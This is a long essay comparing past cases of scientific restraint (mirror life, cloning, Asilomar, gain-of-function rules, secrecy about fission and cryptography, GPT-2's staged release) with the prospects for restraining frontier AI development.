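Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance.

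In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they were safe. They also asked funders not to pay for such work. Some of them had been pursuing it themselves, including Kate Adamala, who gave up her work toward a mirror cell after learning about the danger.

The incentive to build mirror bacteria is modest so far. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and mirror bacteria might one day manufacture them cheaply. But chemists can already make many such molecules without a living cell, and the call does not seek to restrict that work. Disagreement since then has mostly been about where to stop. At meetings in 2025, scientists discussed whether it would be safe to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part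 of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could be useful in itself but would also be a long step towards a mirror organism.

The call has no legal force. As of autumn 2026 it is less than two years old, and its signatories thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet been able to break it. It may become the best example of scientists refusing a technology before it exists, but for now it mainly shows that researchers can give up their own work when they believe it might kill everyone.

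### When restraint holds

The table compares the five cases with frontier AI. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Private payoff | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Public revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers, higher for others | Many states | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Strong |
| Human cloning | Low | Many laboratories, with difficulty | Low unless someone boasts | Fertility treatment, donors, adoption | Very strong |
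| Heritable editing | Low now, perhaps high later | Many laboratories | Low unless someone boasts | Embryo screening | Strong for enhancement, weak for disease |
| Solar geoengineering | Low for researchers, high for some states | Many for a test, large states for full use | Low for a test, high for full use | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | Mixed |
| Mirror life | Low so far | None yet | Low | Chemical synthesis | Little public awareness |
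| Frontier AI | Very high | Few companies | High for data centres, low for their purpose | Narrower AI, for some uses | Widespread worry, but heavy use |

Where restraint has held, those who refused a technology usually had little to gain from it or could get most of the benefit another way. A couple who can't clone a child can usually have one by other means, and a country with nuclear weapons doesn't need anthrax weapons. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and developed anthrax weapons anyway, so having a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint.

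A norm's survival seems to depend more on actors having little motive to break it than on few actors being able to. Suppose that each capable actor independently has a 1% chance of breaking a norm in any year. With five actors, the norm has a 61% chance of surviving ten years, and with fifty actors the chance is below 1%. But if each of the fifty has a yearly chance of 0.01%, the norm has a 95% chance of surviving ten years. Weak motive may be why the norm against cloning has held although many laboratories could attempt it.

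Detection matters most when somebody wants to cheat. Hardly anyone wanted to clone a child, so it did little harm that a secret attempt would have been hard to detect. The Soviet leadership did want biological weapons, and because the treaty against them had no inspections, other countries had no reliable way to find them.

Public revulsion helps deter anyone who values their reputation. AI Impacts suggests that a drug company that infected volunteers with covid against the rules might not have survived, regardless of the fine. Revulsion has much less effect on a government that can keep its programme secret.

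The people who could refuse a technology also tended not to share in its gains. Regulators get blamed for approving harmful drugs but rarely for delaying good ones. AI Impacts thinks this asymmetry helps explain how regulators can hold back technologies worth billions. It also helps explain why they sometimes hold back good ones, as they probably did with the strep A ban.

Finally, scientists have the most influence while a field is small. A few respected people could keep geoengineering out of the journals for decades, and one of them could end the taboo with a single article. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions statistically, and in nearly all of them the private motives for developing the technology were weak, so they are weak evidence about what would hold back a technology that somebody badly wants.

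### How AI compares

The conditions that seem to matter most for holding back a technology are unfavorable in AI's case. Companies already earn billions from AI and expect far more, and AI Impacts thinks they will probably find it easier to keep the gains than with nuclear power or geoengineering. Hundreds of millions of people use the products and would notice if they disappeared. Thousands of people have also built careers in the field, too many for a few senior scientists to make it taboo.

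Even so, the private payoff depends on how dangerous people think the technology is. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance, *d*, of a disaster, in which case each player loses 10 and neither takes anything from the other. If the rival holds back, a player who builds gains 9 − 20*d* on average, so building is worthwhile only if *d* is below 45%. If the rival builds, holding back loses 10 for certain while building loses 1 + 10*d* on average, so a player should hold back only if *d* is above 90%.

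Grace's example sets *d* at 50%, so each player should do whatever the other does. But she also reports that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, and at that level both players should build. The answer changes if extinction is much worse than losing a contest, as most people would say it is. If each player loses 200 in a disaster, a player whose rival holds back should do the same once *d* is above about 4%. Evidence that AI is dangerous to the people who build it could therefore weaken the temptation to build without any change in the law.

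The small number of companies that can train frontier models gives more reason to hope that limits on AI could be enforced. A government would find their data centres much easier to locate than a fermenter used to grow anthrax. Finding out what the computers were doing would be harder, because a data centre training an AI may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. Inspectors would probably need access to the machines or their records.

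Partial success may also be worth less for AI than for earlier technologies. If half the planned nuclear power stations never open, there is roughly half as much nuclear waste. But a single AI system might be able to cause a global disaster, in which case a norm that stopped nine developers out of ten could still fail. He Jiankui's breach of the norm against heritable gene editing harmed at most a few children and their descendants, and that norm had time to recover.

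### Delay and refusal

All of these cases may be delays rather than refusals. Cloning and embryo editing may still come, and geoengineering may be on its way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, makes this objection about AI in passages Grace quotes. He argues that if the most careful companies backed off, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Because computer chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, he thinks joint restraint by the leading companies would only postpone the disaster.

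Grace accepts that nobody is likely to avoid AGI forever, but argues that delaying it by even a couple of years could be very valuable. Each year of delay gives some of the world's eight billion people another year to work on the problem. Relations between countries and public opinion can also change, and opinion did so within weeks when covid spread in early 2020. She also doubts that a delay would be so short, since regulation and public distaste often slow technologies by much more than a year or two.

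The history of cloning shows that delaying a technology can leave time for a substitute to appear. In the years after Dolly the sheep, the main medical reason to clone human embryos was to obtain stem cells that matched a patient. In 2007, after a ten-year delay, scientists in Japan and the United States showed how to make similar cells from ordinary human skin, without any embryo, and most of the demand for cloned embryos disappeared.

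Geoengineering, by contrast, became more tempting while scientists held back, because continued warming increased both the benefit of dimming the sun and the number of people willing to try it. AI could follow either course. As training gets cheaper, a refusal becomes harder to maintain. The time gained by holding back would have to produce something that reduces the temptation or the danger, such as narrower systems that provide most of the medical benefits, or a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing.

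## Research moratoria and government review in biology

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off some experiments that many of them wanted to do. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. Within seven months, scientists had agreed on terms for resuming the work. Since then, biologists and the US government have repeatedly tried to control dual-use research, whose results can be used both for good and for serious harm.

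### Asilomar

Paul Berg of Stanford, who led the group, had already postponed an experiment of his own. In 1971 he planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg agreed to wait after consulting colleagues. Then in 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a way to insert genes into bacteria that was so simple that many laboratories would soon be able to use it, so persuading one scientist to wait was no longer enough.

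Berg's group asked for a halt to two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they didn't naturally have, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied.

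About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They couldn't say how dangerous the experiments were, because nobody had done them, so they matched precautions to a rough estimate of risk. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene, while high-risk work needed sealed rooms and filtered air. Researchers could add biological containment by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, seemed too risky for any containment then available.

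The NIH turned this scheme into binding guidelines for its grantees in June 1976. For one class of weakened bacteria, it required that no more than one in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. Breeding a strain that weak took over a year, longer than people at Asilomar had expected. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years, after experts concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become capable of causing an epidemic. By the early 1980s, most of the experiments were exempt.

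The moratorium changed what people did, at least for some months, so it passes the test of an effective review. Several conditions helped. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and most of those in the United States depended on the NIH for money. The pause was short, and the agreement at Asilomar let researchers find out which precautions would make a forbidden experiment acceptable. Little money was at stake yet. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, but Genentech, the first company built on it, did not open until 1976.

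It is much less clear whether the moratorium prevented any harm, because the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will keep to a short pause they have designed themselves, but it can't show how they would have behaved if the danger had been real and the pause had needed to last.

Critics objected that the scientists who organised the Asilomar conference had chosen its participants and agenda. David Baltimore told the opening session that participants would not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. The historian Susan Wright and the policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky later argued that scientists had reduced a social question to a technical one about laboratory safety, which they alone were qualified to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

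The Asilomar organisers had a reasonable defence for leaving out biological weapons, since 140 people could agree on laboratory precautions in four days but not on the future of genetic engineering. The omission still looks worse in retrospect, because Soviet weapons scientists were already taking up the new genetics.

### Public hearings in Cambridge

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the question in the same week that the NIH issued its guidelines. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest level of containment. Some of its own biologists opposed the plan, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who often fought with Harvard, held televised public hearings. The council then called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments in the city and later extended the halt.

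It also appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. Krimsky was a member, as were a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The board heard more than 100 hours of evidence from both sides and reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made these conditions law the following month.

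The residents therefore reached nearly the same conclusion about safety as the scientists. But people who would have to live near the laboratory had made the decision, and they could have decided differently. Their ordinance also applied to everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the work, while the NIH guidelines covered only institutions that took NIH funding. Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, so the ordinance evidently didn't deter them.

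Cambridge could do this because a laboratory is in a particular place, and the city it is in can regulate what happens there. Cambridge residents had no say over the same experiment in Boston.

### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams changed H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin, and the NIH funded both. The natural virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

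The US government's biosecurity advisory board saw the results only after the teams had written them up for *Nature* and *Science*. In December 2011 it advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. It had never given such advice before. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted about a year.

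The board changed its mind in March 2012, after reading revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than members had feared, and officials had found no workable way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. Both papers came out in full within three months.

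Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had supported the H5N1 experiments, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature, and that scientists needed such experiments to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments, and that the government commissioned a large risk assessment only after the controversy began. He adds that a coronavirus, not H5N1, caused the next pandemic after the experiments.

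Even if Fauci was right that a pandemic is more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, that doesn't show the research was worth the risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic, and a research programme adds a 0.1% chance of an equally deadly one from a laboratory. The programme is then worthwhile only if its findings reduce the expected deaths from natural pandemics by more than a twentieth. Influenza researchers hoped their results would help others recognise dangerous mutations in viruses from wild birds, which might reduce deaths by that much. But the funders should have estimated the reduction before paying for the work.

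### From pause to policy

The government's first general policy appeared on 29 March 2012, as the board was reconsidering the two papers. Aftergood (2012), in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*, explains that the policy covered certain experiments with 15 named agents and toxins, and that officials could respond by classifying the research or ending its funding. Such a list is easy to apply but misses any pathogen not on it.

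In 2014 staff at government laboratories were exposed to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storage room. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

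NIH staff decided whether a new proposal fell under the pause. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research, describes how an informal committee of NIH scientists handled one proposal in 2016. The American organisation EcoHealth Alliance wanted to fund work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to the campaign group, committee members privately discussed whether the proposal needed stricter scrutiny, then let it through based on assumptions they hadn't checked. The NIH did require EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

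The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and brought in a new review. The NIH and other funders now had to refer a proposal to a panel in the health department if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Two came from the Wisconsin and Rotterdam groups, and the public learned from a journalist that the panel had approved them.

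Three reviews in five years could mean that few scientists proposed such work, or that funders were missing it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found reason to suspect that funders were missing it. It reported in January 2023 that the health department had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could interpret the same proposal differently. It also noted that privately funded research could escape review.

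The health department's inspector general looked at EcoHealth's grants in the same month. The NIH had not referred the coronavirus work to the panel because it had decided the work wasn't reasonably anticipated to create a pandemic pathogen. The auditors found that the NIH had also failed to follow up when a progress report due in September 2019 didn't arrive. The report, which EcoHealth submitted in August 2021, described an experiment with altered viruses that the NIH thought EcoHealth should have reported at once. EcoHealth disputed this and blamed the NIH's online system for the delay. The NIH has said the viruses in those experiments were too different from the covid virus to have been its source.

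A broader policy followed in May 2024 and gave universities a year to prepare. It dropped the short list of agents and required the most dangerous proposals to go to a department-level panel. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement came more than ten months late.

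| Rules | What they covered | Who judged | Strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 guidelines | Recombinant DNA | NIH and local biosafety committees | Loss of NIH grants |
| 2012 policy | Certain experiments with 15 agents | Funding agencies | Classifying the work or ending its funding |
| 2014 pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous | Funding agencies | No new funding |
| 2017 review | Enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic | Funders, then a health department panel | Refusing funding |
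| 2024 policy | A wider range of agents, in two categories | Scientists and institutions, then a department panel for the riskier category | Refusing or ending funding |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if an experiment might have one of seven outcomes | Scientists, institutions and funders, then a national review body | A ban on federal funding, and up to five years without grants for violations |

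### A pause with no way back

The NIH told researchers in June 2025 that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work in "countries of concern" or places with poor oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in place. The agency's definition, as the University of Maine passed it on to its staff, covered any work that made a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible, which could describe much ordinary microbiology.

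The suspensions affected tuberculosis researchers most. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants, 12 of which officials had flagged under the clause about resistance to treatment. Scientists often grow drug-resistant bacteria to find out how a drug works. The group also found that an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards of all kinds for possible suspension. In a July 2025 letter, ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, complained that the NIH had halted experiments that had been standard and safe for more than 40 years, and reported that agencies disagreed about what the order meant.

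An article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. It points out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics.

As of early October 2026, those projects are still on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars them from resuming until the new national review body exists, which is due by 18 October, and agencies have issued guidance, which is due by 17 November. Scientists whose work stopped in 2025 have waited for more than a year without knowing whether any precaution would be good enough, while those of 1974 knew within seven months what they had to do to resume.

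NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposes to replace the older guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar, with a policy covering all biomedical research on "biohazards", including unmodified pathogens. Low-risk work would face less paperwork. According to NIH's comparison of the two policies (2026), institutions would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve the promise every four years. The policy would still apply only to institutions that take NIH money.

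### How the 2026 rules work

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that are meant to produce, do produce or run a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if they could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The seven outcomes include helping a biological agent to spread, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms.

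NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. The policy is the first to use the term, but the 1976 guidelines also banned some experiments, including ones that spread drug resistance to germs that wouldn't naturally acquire it. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and says it would rule out experiments like those of 2011.

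A scientist has to stop and get an experiment reviewed even if it only might meet the two conditions. "Might" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. This definition gives more guidance than the phrase "reasonably anticipated" did, but reviewers can still disagree about whether 2% is trivial. They can also miss risks that accumulate across experiments. If a laboratory does 20 experiments, each with an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerous strain, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

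The policy relies heavily on the second condition, because the seven outcomes include some routine procedures. Laboratories often adapt a human virus to mice so that they can test drugs, which changes the species it infects. Whether the policy forbids this depends on what "could" happen afterwards. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

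The scientist applying for the grant first judges whether the work falls under the policy and must declare the answer in writing. A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution then helps to assess the risks and benefits of any doubtful work. The funder checks the declarations and sends doubtful cases to the national body, which should answer within 90 days where practicable. It may also check up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared harmless. A false or mistaken declaration would therefore have at most a one in four chance of being in that sample, and reviewers could still miss the problem.

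Members of the local committee must have no conflict of interest, but their employer has one because it receives part of the grant. Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy*, written by a critic of gain-of-function research, predicted that similar committees under the 2024 rules would approve risk assessments that scientists had largely copied from an old report. This was a guess, since the committees had hardly begun work. However, local experts know the laboratory and are more likely to hear when something goes wrong.

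The national body is supposed to be an independent third party, but funding agencies will set it up, government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts, and it will only advise the agency that wants to fund the work. This is still better than letting the NIH decide alone whether to refer its own projects, as long as the members are willing to oppose the NIH.

A scientist whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. If the government finds a violation, it can cancel grants immediately and bar the institution from federal life-science funding for up to five years. An institution that falsely certifies its compliance may also face a fraud claim. These penalties would be ruinous for a large university. Institutions will probably watch their scientists more closely as a result, but they may also discourage useful work that looks hard to defend.

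The policy doesn't bind companies that take no federal money. It only "strongly encourages" them to follow equivalent rules, with a warning that they may not get federal money later if they don't. Its drafters admit that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need a new law. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM would prefer the government to invest in safer facilities and training rather than ban research that could help detect and treat disease.

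### Proposals for a better review

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, draw on these faults, most of which are old, to propose rules for a newer problem, the data that companies and universities use to train AI models for biology. They want definitions precise enough that a scientist can tell in advance which rules apply. They also want a neutral body to enforce the rules, and object that American oversight has been left to the NIH, which funds the research, and to committees at the institutions that do it. Their proposal would give scientists an answer by a fixed date and a right to appeal, and would cover private laboratories.

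The 2026 policy partly meets the second and third of these demands, with its national body and 90-day target, but provides no way to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that could bind everyone. They think agencies should act first if Congress is slow, as the NIH did after Asilomar.

The proposed board would sort new data into five levels by how much it could help an AI model design a dangerous virus. The lowest level, which includes the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. At the higher levels, scientists would have to apply for access and run their programs on a secure computer, and only results that somebody had checked could be released. There would be exceptions during an outbreak, when sharing data quickly saves lives.

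Some evidence suggests that withholding data makes a difference. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. When some of the scheme's authors trained it further on human viruses, its predictions improved, including those about which variants of the covid virus would evade immunity. The authors acknowledge that the five levels are preliminary. The scheme would need revision if future models can learn enough from harmless data to fill the gaps.

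### What carries over to AI

Few organisations can train frontier AI models, just as few could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, but the other conditions that helped at Asilomar are mostly missing. The NIH spends somewhat under $50 billion a year, and losing its funding can end an academic biologist's career. The four largest American technology companies plan to invest about 15 times as much in 2026, nearly all of it their own or their investors' money, so the threat of losing a research grant wouldn't make them delay anything.

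Biology's review system is weakest over private companies, which is where review of AI would have to start. A government could still attach conditions to other things AI companies need, such as chips, electricity or public contracts. It would probably need a law to do so, as the 2026 policy's drafters concluded about privately funded biology. The Cambridge ordinance is a better precedent than the NIH guidelines because it applied to everyone, regardless of who funded the work.

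The 2026 policy does little to regulate AI itself. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that scientists may use federal money to design new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, and that review begins when they propose to make one. In the meantime, an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology. Starting review at that stage makes some sense, because a design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it, and builders usually have to order DNA from a company. In June 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and others asked Congress to require those companies to screen their orders.

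AI capability research has no equivalent step, because the design and the product are both software. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI to speed up fields that can check results on a computer more than fields that need physical experiments. AI research mostly belongs to the first group, but it needs a great deal of computing, which a reviewer could at least measure.

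Physical containment doesn't transfer well to AI either. A scientist can study a virus in a sealed room, where it stays unless it leaks. An AI company can lock up its computers, but it earns money by letting millions of people use the models on them, and a thief can copy a model without removing the original. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s are a closer parallel to models like Evo 2, whose developers left out dangerous knowledge from the start. But the NIH could require bacteria that almost never survived outside the laboratory, while anyone with a copy of Evo 2, some viral data and enough skill can restore part of what its developers left out. That is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data as well.

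Reviewing biology experiments in advance relies on researchers being able to describe them before doing them, and this assumption may be the hardest to transfer to AI. A biologist applying for a grant names the virus and the planned change, so reviewers at least know what they are evaluating. A company planning to train a larger language model can describe the computers and the data, and predict roughly how much better the model will get at predicting text, but it knows much less about which abilities will appear. Deciding whether the model is "reasonably anticipated" to help with bioweapons would be even harder than answering the equivalent question in biology.

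Review during the work is easier to adapt to AI. The NIH required EcoHealth to stop its experiments at a measurable limit, tenfold growth. A regulator could require an AI company to test a model at intervals during training and to stop if the model passed a set score on a dangerous task. Someone outside the company would need to see the scores promptly, though; the NIH waited almost two years for EcoHealth's report.

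## Withholding results from publication

If nobody stops a dangerous experiment, the researchers can still withhold the results. Scientists usually dislike doing this, because they earn credit by publishing and rely on readers to catch mistakes. Unlike a moratorium, withholding happens after the research is done, so it mainly affects who else can use the results and how soon.

### Nuclear fission

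The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone knew how to start one. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in 1935 Szilard proposed an agreement under which physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the idea. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the methods he then had in mind.

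In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, the reaction might sustain itself and perhaps explode. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, but Fermi dismissed the idea.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he remembered telling Joliot that nothing should be published if uranium emitted neutrons. The letter that Weart describes was more tentative. In it, Szilard wrote that steps should perhaps be taken and that he would cable if anyone agreed on them. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

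The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold their papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing. Szilard's friends then cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

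Joliot refused to withhold his results. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, attributes this to a single letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart found that the French also believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement. They hoped to develop nuclear power too, and expected trouble raising money for it if others published first. A mistaken American press release had already credited a laboratory in Washington with their discovery.

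Only the Columbia group was doing the same experiment as Joliot's team, and it had agreed to wait. The French thought that scientists everywhere were doing it, but their excuse that someone else would publish anyway was much weaker than they believed. In April they published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

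Attitudes changed as the war went on. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Columbia's George Pegram persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so graphite could be used to slow them down in a reactor. In mid-1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to which journal editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing. Its members reviewed the papers by post and advised the editors whether to print them. The system was voluntary, and Smyth reports complete cooperation. Breit assured authors that he expected their papers to be published eventually, with the original dates. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists extra, because they would lose most by staying unknown.

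Withholding Fermi's figure may have mattered a great deal. Later in 1940 German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead and never got enough. Weart thinks publishing the figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some historians doubt this, because German officials may also have rejected very pure graphite over its cost.

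But readers can notice when papers stop appearing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly inferred a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one. A New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* says it isn't clear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, since Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. The Americans had also done little to hide the lack of papers. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and said that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

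The papers that did appear also helped Soviet scientists. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway explains that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, wondered whether to publish a method for calculating how much uranium a bomb would need, and then published it. Two Soviet physicists built on his method and calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. They hadn't published that result when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and the work stopped.

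In 1940 the physicists managed to give sensitive details only to people who needed them, which American officials couldn't do with the bird flu papers in 2012. Few laboratories did the work, most of the leading scientists knew one another, and nearly all of them feared the same enemy. But their secrecy helped their own side build an atomic bomb first, and was not an attempt to prevent one.

### Cryptography

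In the 1970s American academics began to make important discoveries in cryptography, the study of codes, a field previously left largely to the National Security Agency (NSA). One was public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. In 1977 an engineering society received a letter warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that the writer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director later denied trying to suppress the research. The society went ahead with the symposium, although professors presented some students' papers for them so that the work would have their universities' legal backing.

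The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. It also wanted to protect American equipment, some of which had been in service since soon after the Second World War. But banks and other businesses also needed good encryption, so too much secrecy could make the country less secure.

A study group made up of academics and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review and proposed instead that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could ignore the committee's conclusion. One member of the study group, George Davida, opposed any restraint and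 warned that a voluntary system could become compulsory. In 1978 the government had temporarily forbidden him to disclose his own invention, under threat of two years in prison.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein says the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a substantial share of authors were probably cooperating. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published, because a journal could be preparing to print it while the agency was still reading it.

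Nobody seems to have formally ended the scheme. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, and reports that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that academic research had apparently suffered no lasting harm. But by then the scheme mattered much less. It had suited a few dozen American researchers who mostly knew each other. As companies and foreign universities took up cryptography, an agreement with American academics probably covered a shrinking part of the field. The government's main disputes were now over exports of encryption products and a chip that would let police recover the keys to encrypted calls.

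British intelligence kept its work on public-key cryptography completely secret until 1997. Its mathematicians had worked out the main ideas between 1970 and 1974. One of them, Clifford Cocks, found the best-known method in 1973, and researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977, so secrecy gave British intelligence a lead of about four years.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage with several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a paper about the model but released only a small version, about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

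Others replicated GPT-2 during those nine months. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a version and planned to release it, then changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released theirs that August after spending about $50,000 on computing to train it. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

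OpenAI used the delay to have outside researchers study possible misuse. A team at Cornell found that readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. When OpenAI released it, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

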